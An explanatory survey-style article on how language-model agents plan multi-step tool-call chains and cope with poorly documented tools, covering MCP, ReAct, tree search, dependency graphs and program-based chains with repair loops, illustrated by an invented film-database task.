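# How language models plan chains of tool calls and learn unfamiliar tools by probing

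## What a tool call is and what a model must know to chain several

A language model is a computer program that reads text and produces a continuation of it. By itself it cannot check today's weather, open a file or send a message, and its knowledge stops where its training data stopped. Tool calling lets it work around some of these limits. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search engine, a database query or a program that moves files. It has a name, takes arguments (the values it works on) and returns a response. The model writes a request for the tool in a fixed format, other software runs the tool, and the response is added to the text the model reads. A language model that does this in a loop, using the responses to decide what to do next, is called an agent.

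Many tasks require a tool chain, a sequence of calls in which later calls use what earlier ones returned. A developer can script the order in advance, but only for tasks they foresaw and tools that are documented. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to remove both limits by having the model work out the order itself and learn unfamiliar tools by trying them. This saves a great deal of human work, but an agent may delete records or send messages when nobody has checked its understanding of what the tools do.

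### How a call works

Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, write a tool as a set of four things:

t = {n, d, p, e}

Here n is the tool's name and d is the documentation that explains what it does. The parameters p list the arguments the tool accepts, with a description of each and whether it is required. The executable function e is the code that runs when the tool is called. The model reads n, d and p for every available tool, but never e.

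Take, as an invented example, a film database with a tool called `search_person`, which accepts a name. A user asks about a director, and the model M starts to write. In the notation of Hallinan and colleagues, it draws a text s from a probability distribution that depends on the user's request q and on everything it has read about the k tools:

s ~ P_M(s | q, (n₁, d₁, p₁), …, (nₖ, dₖ, pₖ))

If a tool would help, s contains a structured call, c = ⟨n, args⟩. In practice, this is formatted text such as `{"name": "search_person", "arguments": {"name": "Ana Reyes"}}`. The software around the model detects the call, runs the function to get a response, r = e(args), and adds r to the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it writes the next word. The model then either makes another call or answers the user.

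The model only writes text, and whether anything happens in the world depends on the software that reads it. The model also has to choose a tool and fill in its arguments without seeing the tool's code. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same four-part notation and describes the model as having incomplete information.

Tool descriptions, the user's request, the model's reasoning and every tool response take up room in the context, which has a limited length. With many tools connected, a model can run out of space before it finishes the task. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) attributes this to the common practice of copying descriptions and responses into the context in full.

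### The Model Context Protocol

Most of the tools in recent research connect to the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Until then, developers had to write separate code to connect each data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered one open standard to replace this custom code.

Under MCP, a program called a server offers tools, and the application that runs the model, called the client, connects to it. The client sends a `tools/list` request and gets back the name, description and input schema of each tool. The input schema is a formal description of the arguments the tool accepts. It specifies whether each argument is text or a number and which ones are required. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the function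 and replies.

A failed tool call can return two kinds of error. An unknown tool name or a malformed request produces a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix. A bad value, such as a departure date in the past, produces an ordinary response with an error flag and an explanation. The *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) recommends that clients pass these explanations to the model so it can correct the call and try again. It also describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a user asking for each one, and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

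The protocol is widely used. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits when it released a new version of the specification on 28 July. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. Many more exist outside it because anyone can publish one. Wang and colleagues collected 10,831 from public sites.

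The July version of the protocol removed sessions, which had let a server track which calls belonged together. A server that needs to keep something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now returns an identifier from one tool and takes it as an argument to the next. The protocol's developers prefer this to hidden session state because the model can see the identifier and pass it from tool to tool, but it also makes the model responsible for carrying the identifier through the chain.

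### A chain of fourteen calls

The invented film database has two more tools besides `search_person`:

| Tool | What it needs | What the next step takes from its response |
|---|---|---|
| `search_person(name)` | a person's name | the person's `person_id` |
| `person_credits(person_id)` | an identifier for a person | a `film_id` for each film |
| `film_details(film_id)` | an identifier for a film | the running time |

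The task is to find the longest of a director's 12 films. No single tool can answer it. The model has to look up the director, get the list of films, and then ask for the details of each film and compare the running times:

r₁ = search_person(name)

r₂ = person_credits(the person_id in r₁)

r₂₊ⱼ = film_details(the j-th film_id in r₂), for j = 1, …, 12

That makes 1 + 1 + 12 = 14 calls. The user supplies only the name. Every other argument is an identifier like 5120, which means nothing outside the database and can't be guessed or remembered from training. A dependency exists when one tool needs a value or state that only another tool can supply. *Chain of Tools* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) calls such values private arguments.

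The dependencies fix part of the order. `person_credits` must run after `search_person`, but the 12 `film_details` calls that follow can run in any order or all at once. For a director with n films, the chain has 2 + n calls, and n appears only in the second response. Until then, the model can plan to "look up every film on the list", but it cannot write out the individual `film_details` calls.

Names and input schemas give the model only part of the information it needs to chain tools. From the input schema of `film_details`, it can learn that the tool takes a number called `film_id`. It must also know that `person_credits` returns such numbers, and where they are in the response. It also needs to know whether the credits list includes films in which the director only acted, whether the list stops at the first ten entries, and whether the running time is in minutes for every film. A wrong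 guess about any of these could give the user the wrong film without any tool reporting an error.

### What tool documentation leaves out

Tool documentation, in the broad sense, is all the text and schemas that describe to a model what a tool does and how to call it. Shi and colleagues list what a full set contains: the tool's purpose, its required arguments, a schema for its response, and the statuses a call can end in. Few published tools have all of this, and they most often lack a description of what the call returns.

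The MCP specification is partly responsible, because it requires an input schema but makes the output schema optional. All 1,856 MCP tools in the sample of *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) had a name, a description and an input schema, but only 234, about one in eight, had an output schema. If a tool has an output schema, the server must return data that fits it, so a model can rely on the field names before it makes the call. For the other tools, the model has to get the field names from the written description, if they are there.

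Often it is not. Wang and colleagues compared the descriptions of tools on their 10,831 servers with the code behind them, and found:

- 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning
- 3,093 cases with no description of the return values
- 1,285 cases with no description of a parameter
- 773 cases in which the description left out a side effect, that is, a change the call makes besides returning a response

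GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, made the comparisons, so the exact counts may be somewhat off, but the gap between the two studies is probably real. Tool descriptions lack an output schema far more often than they omit return values entirely, because many developers describe the response in a sentence and never write a formal schema. That sentence may be enough for a model that calls one tool and reads the result, but it is a weaker basis for planning thirteen further calls.

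Wrong descriptions are arguably worse than missing ones, because they give the model no reason to test a parameter first, as a missing description would. Leaving side effects out of a description matters a lot if the tool sends an email, but little in a film database, where every call only reads data.

Wang and colleagues also measured how description quality affects which tool a model picks. A clear statement of what the tool is for and when to use it raised the selection rate by 11.6 percentage points, and complete information, including return values, raised it by 5.9. The experiment measured only the choice of a tool, so it doesn't show how much information about return values matters in a chain. There, a model needs that information mostly after choosing the tool, when it has to extract something from the response and pass it on.

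### Two kinds of opaque tool

An opaque tool is one whose behaviour a model cannot learn from the documentation. Hallinan and colleagues separate two causes.

With documentation opacity, the tool behaves regularly enough to be described, but the description is missing or wrong. Old company systems are like this when a few employees know how to use them and nobody has written it down. Many of the tools that Wang and colleagues examined are also like this.

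A tool is intrinsically opaque when nobody, including the people who built it, can describe it fully. The standard examples are search engines, complex simulations, and tools that contain a language model. A search tool may have a simple schema, with one string of text as input and a list of results as output, but the schema doesn't specify which documents the tool covers, how it ranks them, or whether it works better with keywords or whole questions.

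Hallinan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two question-answering tools that are asked how long a person with flu is contagious. One draws on sources such as Reddit and answers that most people are contagious for five to seven days after symptoms appear. The other cites a journal of epidemiology and adds that the contagious period starts about a day before symptoms. Anyone deciding whether to visit a grandparent would want the second answer, but if a model's only information about the tools is that both answer questions, it has no basis for choosing between them.

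The distinction affects how much a model can learn. If `person_credits` only lacks an output schema, one successful call reveals most of the field names, and a correct note about them stays correct until someone changes the tool. But if `search_person` ranks people with similar names by some learned measure of relevance, a model could call it a hundred times and learn a useful rule of thumb, such as adding a birth year for common names, and the rule would still sometimes fail. A tool can be opaque in both ways. In either case, unless someone improves the documentation, the model has to learn by black-box probing, which means calling the tool and observing the responses without seeing the code.

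### From single calls to a hand-written loop

Early work on tool calling stopped well short of chains. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion trained weights, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. They wanted to avoid paying people to label thousands of examples, so they had the model produce its own training data:

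1. They wrote a handful of example calls for each tool and prompted the model to insert possible calls into ordinary web text.
2. They ran all of these calls and collected the responses.
3. They kept a call only if it helped the model predict the words that followed.
4. They trained the model further on the text with the surviving calls in place.

The third step tested whether each call helped the model predict the words that followed. Let L⁺ be the model's prediction error on those words when it sees both the call and the response. Let L⁻ be the smaller of its errors with no call and with the call but no response. The researchers kept a call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold they set for each tool. For example, in a sentence about 400 of 1,400 participants passing a test, the call Calculator(400 / 1400) returns 0.29, which makes the next words, "29%", much easier to predict.

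This worked well for single calls. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4, against 7.5 for the original GPT-J and 14.0 for GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size. With tool calls switched off, Toolformer scored 14.8, so most of the gain came from the calculator.

But Toolformer could not feed one tool's output into another. Schick and colleagues had generated the calls for each tool independently, so the training data contained no chains. They also allowed at most one call per input during testing, to keep the model from calling tools endlessly. That limit would have stopped it after the first of the fourteen calls in the film task. For questions about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer plays for, the best approach would have been to get the date from the calendar and then include it in a question to the question-answering tool. Toolformer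 could not do this, and it used the calendar on only 0.2% of these questions.

Developers then chained tool calls by running the model in a loop. Shi and colleagues describe the usual form as plan, execute, observe. The model plans the next step and writes the arguments, the software executes the call, and the response goes into the context for the model to observe before it plans again. A developer writes most of the control flow, which is the set of rules that determine which step comes next. The model chooses which tool to call, but the developer has it make one choice at a time, in a set format, and read each result before choosing again.

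Such a loop can complete the film task in fourteen rounds, and by the last round the context holds every response from the database. Shi and colleagues, who proposed a replacement, objected that a hand-designed workflow suits the situations its designer had in mind and keeps the model's planning local, so performance falls on long tasks. They also objected that models in these systems could use only tools that a person had demonstrated or programming functions learned in training.

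## Planning one call at a time or searching over possible sequences

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the hand-written loop its standard form. Before each call, the model writes a thought, a short piece of reasoning in plain language. After the call, it receives the tool's response, called an observation. The model commits to each call without comparing it with other ways of doing the task. A planner can instead lay out several possible sequences and choose among them, much as a chess program does. This takes more computation, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how long the chain is, whether the agent can undo a call, and how easily it can tell a good result from a bad one.

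### ReAct on the film task

At step t, the agent's context is everything it has observed and done so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here each o is an observation and each a is an action. The model samples its next action from a distribution π(aₜ | cₜ). Without ReAct, the action comes from a set A of possible calls. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all text the model could write. A thought is an action from L. It changes nothing outside the model and gets no response, but it is added to the context, so it can affect later calls.

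In the film task, the model might first think that it needs an identifier for the director, Ana Reyes. It calls `search_person` and gets back 5120. It then calls `person_credits(5120)`, which returns 14 entries, two of them labelled "actor". In its next thought, the model can leave out those two films and decide to look up the other 12. It could not have named the two films in a plan written in advance, because the labels first appear in the second response. The model then calls `film_details` in 12 separate rounds, compares the running times and answers.

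The drawback of planning one call at a time is that the model rereads its context in every round. In a task with 14 calls, by the time the model answers, it has read the first response 14 times, the second 13 times, and so on, for a total of 105 readings. Caching reduces the computation needed for rereading, but the old responses still take up space in the context window.

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on Google's PaLM-540B, with a few worked examples in the prompt. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for calls without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without calls. ReAct did better than reasoning alone at checking factual claims, scoring 60.9% against 56.3%. The researchers read 50 of the failed HotpotQA runs. In 47% of them the reasoning went wrong, often because the model kept repeating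 the same thought and call. In another 23%, a search returned nothing useful.

Based on its experiments, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's gains to the similarity between the worked examples and the test task rather than to mixing reasoning with calls. This is a good reason to doubt the early scores. The finding matters less for a chain like the film task, where the model has to read the response to `search_person` before it can call `person_credits`, however well it reasons in between.

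### How errors add up over a chain

Suppose that each call succeeds with probability p, that calls succeed or fail independently, and that one failure ruins the result. A chain of n calls then succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

If each call succeeds 95% of the time, the 14-call chain succeeds about 49% of the time (0.95¹⁴), rising to about 87% with 99% reliability per call. For a director with 40 films, the chain has 42 calls and these success rates fall to 12% and 66%. To finish the 14-call chain 95% of the time, an agent would need about 99.6% reliability per call.

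The formula shows why longer chains fail more often, but real chains can do better or worse than it predicts. It overestimates success when errors spread. If `search_person` returns the wrong Ana Reyes, the 13 calls that follow all run normally and return accurate data about the wrong person. Each is a false success, meaning a call that runs without an error but gives a wrong result. Later calls may also be less reliable than early ones because the context is longer. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) made agents keep working until they had filled a set amount of context. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and agents failed some tasks with a large allowance that they had solved with a small one. The researchers attribute this partly to the accumulated history and partly to chance differences between runs.

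The formula is too pessimistic when the agent can recover. If it notices and repairs a share r of its failed calls, the effective reliability per call is

p′ = p + (1 − p)r

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, p′ is 0.99, so an agent that repairs four out of five mistakes raises its chance of finishing the film task from 49% to 87%. A test of single calls would not measure this skill.

Multiplying per-call accuracy can badly underestimate how often an agent completes its tasks. For *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) built SLATE, a simulated online shop with 1,000 tools, and ran ReAct on it with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. The agent picked the expected tool in 66.4% of the steps that needed one. At that rate, even five calls in a row would all match only 13% of the time, yet the agent completed 29.3%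 of the tasks. This is probably more because several SLATE tools do overlapping jobs, so an unexpected choice can still produce the right result, than because the agent recovered from mistakes.

### Backing out of a dead end

A ReAct agent can try something else after a mistake, but it follows only one sequence of calls and keeps the failed attempts in its context. With tree search, the model can explore several sequences. Each node of the tree is a call and its response, and the branches below it are different calls the model could make next.

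Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, applied this to 16,464 functions from real web services. They wanted examples of successful tool chains to train a smaller model on, and even GPT-4 often failed to find a valid one with ReAct. Their depth-first decision tree works as follows:

1. The model makes a call, reads the response and continues down the same path.
2. If the path looks hopeless, it calls a special function named "Finish by Giving Up".
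3. The software goes back to an earlier node, shows the model what it already tried from there, and asks for something different.
4. The search ends when the model calls "Finish with Final Answer" or the budget runs out.

Suppose the database contains two people called Ana Reyes, and the model picks the identifier of an actor who has never directed. `person_credits` returns no directed films, so the model abandons that branch, goes back to the response from `search_person` and tries the other identifier. The researchers chose depth-first search because they needed only one valid path per task. Breadth-first search, which extends every branch by one call before going deeper, would have made many unnecessary calls.

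With ChatGPT as the model, ReAct completed 35.3% of the tasks and the tree search completed 63.8%. The tree search used more calls, so the researchers also repeated ReAct until it had used as many, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. Repeated ReAct solved 44.5%. The tree search's advantage was largest on the hardest group of tasks, where it solved 62.8% and repeated ReAct solved 34.6%. ChatGPT also judged which tasks were complete and agreed with human judges 87.1% of the time, so the rates are approximate, but the gap is much too large to come from judging errors.

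The second step is the weak point because the search backtracks only when the model notices a problem. If both people called Ana Reyes are directors, the first identifier leads to a plausible list of films, so the model never tries the other identifier and confidently gives a wrong answer.

### Ranking unfinished plans by cost

Depth-first search follows one path until it fails. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ToolChain*, wanted to work on the most promising unfinished plan at every moment. Their method, ToolChain*, adapts A*, a classical algorithm for finding the cheapest route through a network. It gives each node n a score

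f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the plan so far and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. The algorithm picks the unexpanded node with the lowest f, asks the model for possible next calls, scores them, and repeats. It runs no tools during the search. Only the finished plan goes to the tools.

A call has no natural cost here, so the researchers defined one that is low when a call looks right:

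g(n) = Σᵢ (1 − g₁(i))^α · (1 − g₂(i))^(1−α)

The sum covers every call i on the path up to and including n. The term g₁ measures how closely the plan so far resembles one that worked before. The method compares the plan with each one in its memory, divides the length of the longest sequence of calls they share in the same order by the length of the shorter plan, and takes the highest result. To get g₂, the method asks the model for the next call k times and takes the share of answers that agree on call i. The weight α sets how much g₁ counts relative to g₂.

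The remaining cost has a similar form:

h(n) = (1 − h₁(n))^β · (1 − h₂(n))^(1−β)

Here h₁ is the call's usual position in remembered plans, as a fraction of their length. For h₂, the model generates the rest of the plan, and h₂ is the share of the full plan that was already in place. Zhuang and colleagues chose this indirect measure because models tend to be overconfident when asked directly how close they are to finishing.

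A small tree for the film task, with invented numbers, shows the effect. Setting α = β = 0 switches off the memory, so the cost of a call is 1 minus its share of the samples, and h is the share of the plan still missing. The 12 `film_details` calls count as one step. In this example, the model first calls `person_credits` because the name fits the task, without first getting the identifier that the call needs.

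| Round | New plan | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `person_credits` (6 of 10 samples) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | `search_person` (4 of 10) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
| 2 | `person_credits`, `search_person` (5 of 10) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 2 | `person_credits`, `film_details` (5 of 10) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 3 | `search_person`, `person_credits` (9 of 10) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.03 |
| 3 | `search_person`, `film_details` (1 of 10) | 1.50 | 0.33 | 1.83 |
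| 4 | `search_person`, `person_credits`, `film_details` (10 of 10) | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

In round 1, `person_credits` has the lower score, so the algorithm expands it. The model's samples then disagree about the next call, and the model generates a four-call plan to make up for the missing identifier. Both continuations score 1.40, so the algorithm returns to `search_person`, which it had set aside at 1.27, and has a complete plan two rounds later. If nine out of ten samples had agreed on a wrong continuation in round 2, the algorithm would have followed it. The scores measure how well the model's samples agree with each other and with past plans, and no response from the database can correct them during the search.

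Zhuang and colleagues tested four kinds of task, including booking trips and editing spreadsheets. With GPT-3.5-turbo, ToolChain* had an average success rate of 68.5%, against 59.3% for ReAct. With the stronger GPT-4, the lead was smaller, at 74.7% against 69.6%. Removing either half of the score lowered success with GPT-3.5-turbo, to 62.3% without h and 40.3% without g. The drop was larger without g because the search then favoured the shortest plans. ToolChain* was also several times faster than Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates all the remaining steps of a plan before it scores a step.

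### Swapping a failed tool for a similar one

Many calls fail for reasons unrelated to the plan, such as a service being down, and abandoning the branch is then wasteful. *Tool-Planner* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) groups interchangeable tools into toolkits and has the model plan with toolkits instead of individual tools. To form the toolkits, a language model writes a short explanation of what each tool does. A second model turns each explanation into a list of numbers, with similar explanations getting similar numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm uses these numbers to group the tools.

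When a call fails, the agent tries another tool from the same toolkit and keeps the rest of the plan. It writes a new plan only when every tool in the toolkit has failed, and the new plan avoids that toolkit. On APIBench, a set of tasks that call published machine-learning models, GPT-4 completed 76.9% of tasks this way, compared with 70.3% with the ToolLLM tree and 58.1% with ReAct.

This approach depends on the tools in a toolkit being interchangeable, and tools with similar descriptions may not be. The two medical question-answering tools that Hallinan and colleagues compared had the same purpose but gave answers of different quality. Identifiers from one tool may also be useless in another. If `film_details` fails and the agent switches to a second film database, the `film_id` values from the first won't work in the second, and the agent has to look up the films again. Swapping works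 best for tools near the start of a chain or for ones that take ordinary words and dates as arguments.

### Dependency graphs and parallel calls

Running the 12 independent `film_details` calls one after another wastes time. A dependency graph shows which calls can run at the same time. Each node is a call, and an arrow from one call to another means the second depends on the first. The graph must have no cycles, because two calls that depended on each other could never start.

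Software can then schedule the calls in layers. It runs every call that has no arrow pointing to it, removes those calls from the graph, and repeats. For the film task, the layers are `search_person`, then `person_credits`, then all 12 `film_details` calls, so 14 calls take three rounds. The agent can fill in the third layer only once it has the list of films.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan this way in *ParaAgent*. Their library, assembled by September 2026, has 50,011 tools. Three language models voted on the relation between pairs of tools, and a fourth broke ties. The models identified 43,087 hard dependencies, where one tool cannot work without another, and 104,416 soft ones, where an order is sensible but not required. Nearly 17,000 tools had no dependencies. Each library entry requires a name, a description, an input schema and a category, but no information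 about what the tool returns. The voting models therefore had to infer many outputs from the descriptions, so some of the dependencies are probably wrong.

The agent first searches the library for tools it lacks, sending several search requests at once. Then it writes out how the calls it wants to make depend on one another and runs the calls layer by layer. If a tool turns out to be unusable or something is missing, it goes back to searching.

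Yue and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in two stages. It first imitated example runs produced by a team of agents. It then practised in a simulated environment, with rewards for correct format, plans that matched the dependency graph, and solving the task. Success on ToolBench, the ToolLLM project's task collection, rose from 22.1% to 31.9% after the first stage and to 49.7% after the second. On a second benchmark, API-Bank, it rose only from 16% to 24%, or four more tasks out of 50.

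Without the reward for plans that matched the graph, the model took fewer rounds but solved 5.1 percentage points fewer ToolBench tasks. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model made calls before their inputs were ready. A plan can match the graph and still leave out a tool that the task requires, so they scaled the reward by the quality of the final answer. When they removed this scaling, success fell by 9.1 points.

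Calling tools in parallel does not raise success by itself. On ToolBench, a task counted as solved if either of two runs succeeded. Untrained Qwen3-4B solved 30.9% of tasks with ReAct and 29.3% with ordinary parallel calls. The same change lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 41.0% to 31.6% and slightly raised that of GPT-4.1, a stronger OpenAI model, from 53.0% to 55.5%. The trained 4B model reached 59.9%. Most of its lead was on tasks that needed several tools, and GPT-4.1 remained ahead on tasks that needed only one.

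### Whether reasoning models still gain from outside search

ToolLLM and ToolChain* helped models that wrote little before each call. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it acts, so it can weigh and reject alternatives without an external search program. This raises the question of whether such a program still helps.

The comparison by Yue and colleagues suggests that the gain shrinks as models improve. They ran ReAct and ToolLLM's depth-first search with three models on the same tasks:

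| Model | ReAct | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.0% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 52.3% |

But GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so the table shows an effect of general ability. Wei and colleagues tested the question more directly by running GPT-OSS-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on a benchmark with fairly short plans. A form of Monte Carlo tree search did better as they raised its node limit from 10 to 50, though each increase helped less than the last. So a reasoning model can still benefit from search run outside the model.

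They also proposed a cheaper search that branches only where the model is unsure. At every step, the agent samples the next call ten times and runs the most common choice. It records how much the samples disagree, measured as entropy:

E = −Σₐ pₐ ln pₐ

where pₐ is the share of samples that chose call a. Ten identical samples give 0, a nine-to-one split gives 0.33, and an even split between two calls gives 0.69. If the run fails, the agent goes back to the step with the highest entropy, tries one of the other sampled calls, and redoes everything after it. Entropy is a fair guide to where the mistake is. With a small open model on SLATE, the tool choice was wrong in 51% of the steps with the lowest entropy and in over 90% of those with the highest.

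With Claude Sonnet 4, this method completed 54.0% of the SLATE tasks, against 36.5% for Monte Carlo tree search on a similar budget and 29.3% for ReAct. But the search could make up to five attempts at each task, and it used the benchmark's answer key to check whether each one had failed. With no retries, it completed only 32%. Most of the gain therefore came from retrying until the answer key showed success, which an agent with a real user could not do.

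Li, Ming and colleagues tested ten models, including the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, without an answer key. Sampling several attempts made it more likely that at least one was right, but the models often failed to pick it out. Extra attempts help more when a program can score each one, though even then independent attempts soon stop helping. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such tasks, including formal proofs and code for graphics processors, in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. Ten teams of ten collaborating agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, also links the benefit of search to how reliably the results can be verified.

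A newer approach lets the model direct the search. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's state at intervals and has the model write a short summary of each. The model reads the summaries, picks a state to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. The software then restores that state without the clutter from other branches. On difficult research questions, a trained 4B model answered 48.8% correctly this way and 41.5% with ReAct. Nearly all the gain was on harder questions. On those that a separate ReAct agent had failed in all eight attempts, accuracy rose from 3.9% to 13.4%, while on easy ones it rose from 90.5% to 92.7%. With almost eight times as much context, ReAct reached only 42.7%. TreeFlex wrote about seven times as much text as ReAct and made nearly six times as many search and reading calls.

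That 4B model was not a reasoning model, but the 9B model the researchers used for software repairs was. With it, TreeFlex fixed 54.9% of the bugs after training, while FoldAgent, which hands subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only a report from each, fixed 43.3%. But before any training, a better prompt had raised FoldAgent from 31.7% to 49.5%, close to untrained TreeFlex's 51.1%. Much of a search method's apparent benefit can therefore depend on how well the method it is compared with was set up.

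These results support adding search outside a reasoning model mainly when a reliable check exists, such as a test suite. The models tested are small or date from 2025, and stronger ones may need such search less. For tasks without a check, the evidence for search is thin, and judging whether a chain worked is itself difficult. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) notes that an external check is usually more reliable than a language model's own judgment but takes special tools to build.

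### Choosing a planner

Waiting for a response before deciding what to do next is worthwhile when the response could change the plan. Yue and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 with ReAct solved 34.1% of ToolBench tasks when it had to fix its set of tools at the start, and 53.0% when it could look for more along the way. Once the tools are fixed, waiting for responses may matter less. ReWOO, a method that plans its calls before seeing any results, solved 37.0% with the same model, slightly more than ReAct's 34.1%, though it did worse than ReAct on API-Bank.

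Searching with real calls also requires a way to return to an earlier state. In a film database, abandoning a branch wastes only time and money, because every call just reads data. But if the branch included sending an email or paying for a ticket, abandoning it does not undo those actions. TreeFlex restores a saved copy of the software project, and Wei and colleagues could repeat calls freely because their shop was a simulation. For real systems, they suggest using saved states, rollback and calls that are safe to repeat instead. ToolChain* avoids the problem by searching before it runs anything, but then it cannot learn from the responses. When an agent cannot reverse a call, it is safer to plan without running it or to experiment in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and then make the real call once.

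The extra time and rounds that search takes can also determine whether it is worth using. On SLATE with Claude Sonnet 4, ReAct took 195 seconds per task, Monte Carlo tree search took 620 and branching on entropy took 718. With Qwen3-4B, depth-first search took an average of 19.5 rounds per task, compared with 3.7 for the trained ParaAgent. Search makes sense when a task is difficult, there is a reliable check, and calls can be undone. There is little reason to use it for the film task, because the right order of calls is clear once the model has learned what each tool returns.

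In that case, an agent would do best to make the first two calls one at a time, read the list of films, and then send the 12 `film_details` calls together. It could also write those 12 calls as a loop in a short program, as in Automatic Tool Chain and CodeAct, so that handling a director with 200 films would take no more planning than handling one with 12.

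## Writing the whole chain as a program and repairing it

The model can also write a single program for the whole chain, which calls the tools, passes values between them and prints the answer. The model plans before it has seen any response, as in ToolChain*, but a program can contain loops and conditions, so later calls can still depend on what the tools return.

### The film task in six lines

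For the director Ana Reyes, the program could look like this:

```python
people = search_person(name="Ana Reyes")
credits = person_credits(person_id=people[0]["person_id"])
films = [c for c in credits if c["role"] == "director"]
details = [film_details(film_id=f["film_id"]) for f in films]
longest = max(details, key=lambda d: d["running_time"])
print(longest["title"], longest["running_time"])
```

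The first line looks up the name. The second takes the identifier of the first person found (Python counts from 0) and gets the list of credits. The third drops the films in which she only acted, the fourth looks up each remaining film, and the last two find the longest one and print it. The model can write the program before the number of films is known, because the loop in the fourth line runs once for each.

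The tools still run 14 times, but the model writes text only twice, once to produce the program and once to turn the printed line into an answer. The program keeps the 14 responses in memory, so the model reads only that line. A ReAct agent needs 14 turns for the same calls and rereads the earlier turns at each step, which *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark of tools that depend on one another, describes as a bottleneck.

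Writing a program also gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake. The program contains only three kinds of call, so if the model writes each kind correctly 95% of the time, the program works about 86% of the time (0.95³), compared with 49% for 14 separate calls. The program's success rate stays at 86% for a director with 40 films. These figures assume that the tools don't fail and that every film record has the same format. But a mistake in the loop affects every film.

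### Automatic Tool Chain and its repair loop

Shi, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Tool Learning in the Wild*, built a method around such programs. The first version of their paper, *Chain of Tools*, came out in May 2024 and called the method Automatic Tool Chain. The model M receives the user's request q, the documentation D of the available tools, and an instruction I to write a program that calls them and prints the answer. It writes a program s₁, and the software runs it to get a result r₁:

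s₁ = M(q, D, I)

r₁ = run(s₁)

The documentation has to include the format of each tool's response, since the program extracts values from responses that the model has not seen. If r₁ is an error message, the repair loop begins:

1. The model reads the program and the error message and names the tool t that it thinks caused the error.
2. The model rereads that tool's documentation, dₜ.
3. It writes a new program, taking into account dₜ and all the earlier attempts.
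4. The software runs the new program. If it fails too, the loop starts again, up to three times in all.

The program after attempt j is therefore

sⱼ₊₁ = M(q, dₜ, (s₁, r₁), …, (sⱼ, rⱼ))

Naming a tool first helps because the line that fails is often not the source of the problem. Suppose `film_details` returns the length of a film in a field called `runtime`, but the model guessed `running_time`. All 14 calls succeed, and the program stops at the fifth line, which compares the films and calls no tool. To fix the program, the model has to trace the missing field back to `film_details` and look up the right name.

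The repair loop starts only when the program raises an error, so it misses false successes, where the program finishes but gives a wrong answer. For example, if the database gives some running times in minutes and others in seconds, the program runs to the end and prints the wrong film.

Common software for building agents uses a looser form of repair. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three such systems, including OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain. All three pass a tool's error message back to the model and let it decide whether to retry, within a limit of 25 to 40 steps. None has a separate step for finding the tool that caused the error.

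### Results on ToolFlow

To test long chains, Shi and colleagues created ToolFlow, a set of 224 tasks that use 107 real tools for recipes, weather, games and films. Seven researchers wrote the tasks and their solutions, which average 7.31 calls. In one example, the agent must find a steak recipe and a pasta recipe within limits on carbohydrates and protein, work out which needs less equipment, and count that recipe's ingredients. The agent chose from about 20 tools for each task.

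The table shows the share of tasks that each method solved with two OpenAI models of the time:

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 22.76% | 25.99% |
| CodeAct | 27.82% | not reported |
| ReAct, up to three runs | 28.35% | 30.98% |
| ToolLLM's tree search, up to three runs | 44.70% | 50.46% |
| Automatic Tool Chain | 60.21% | 65.74% |

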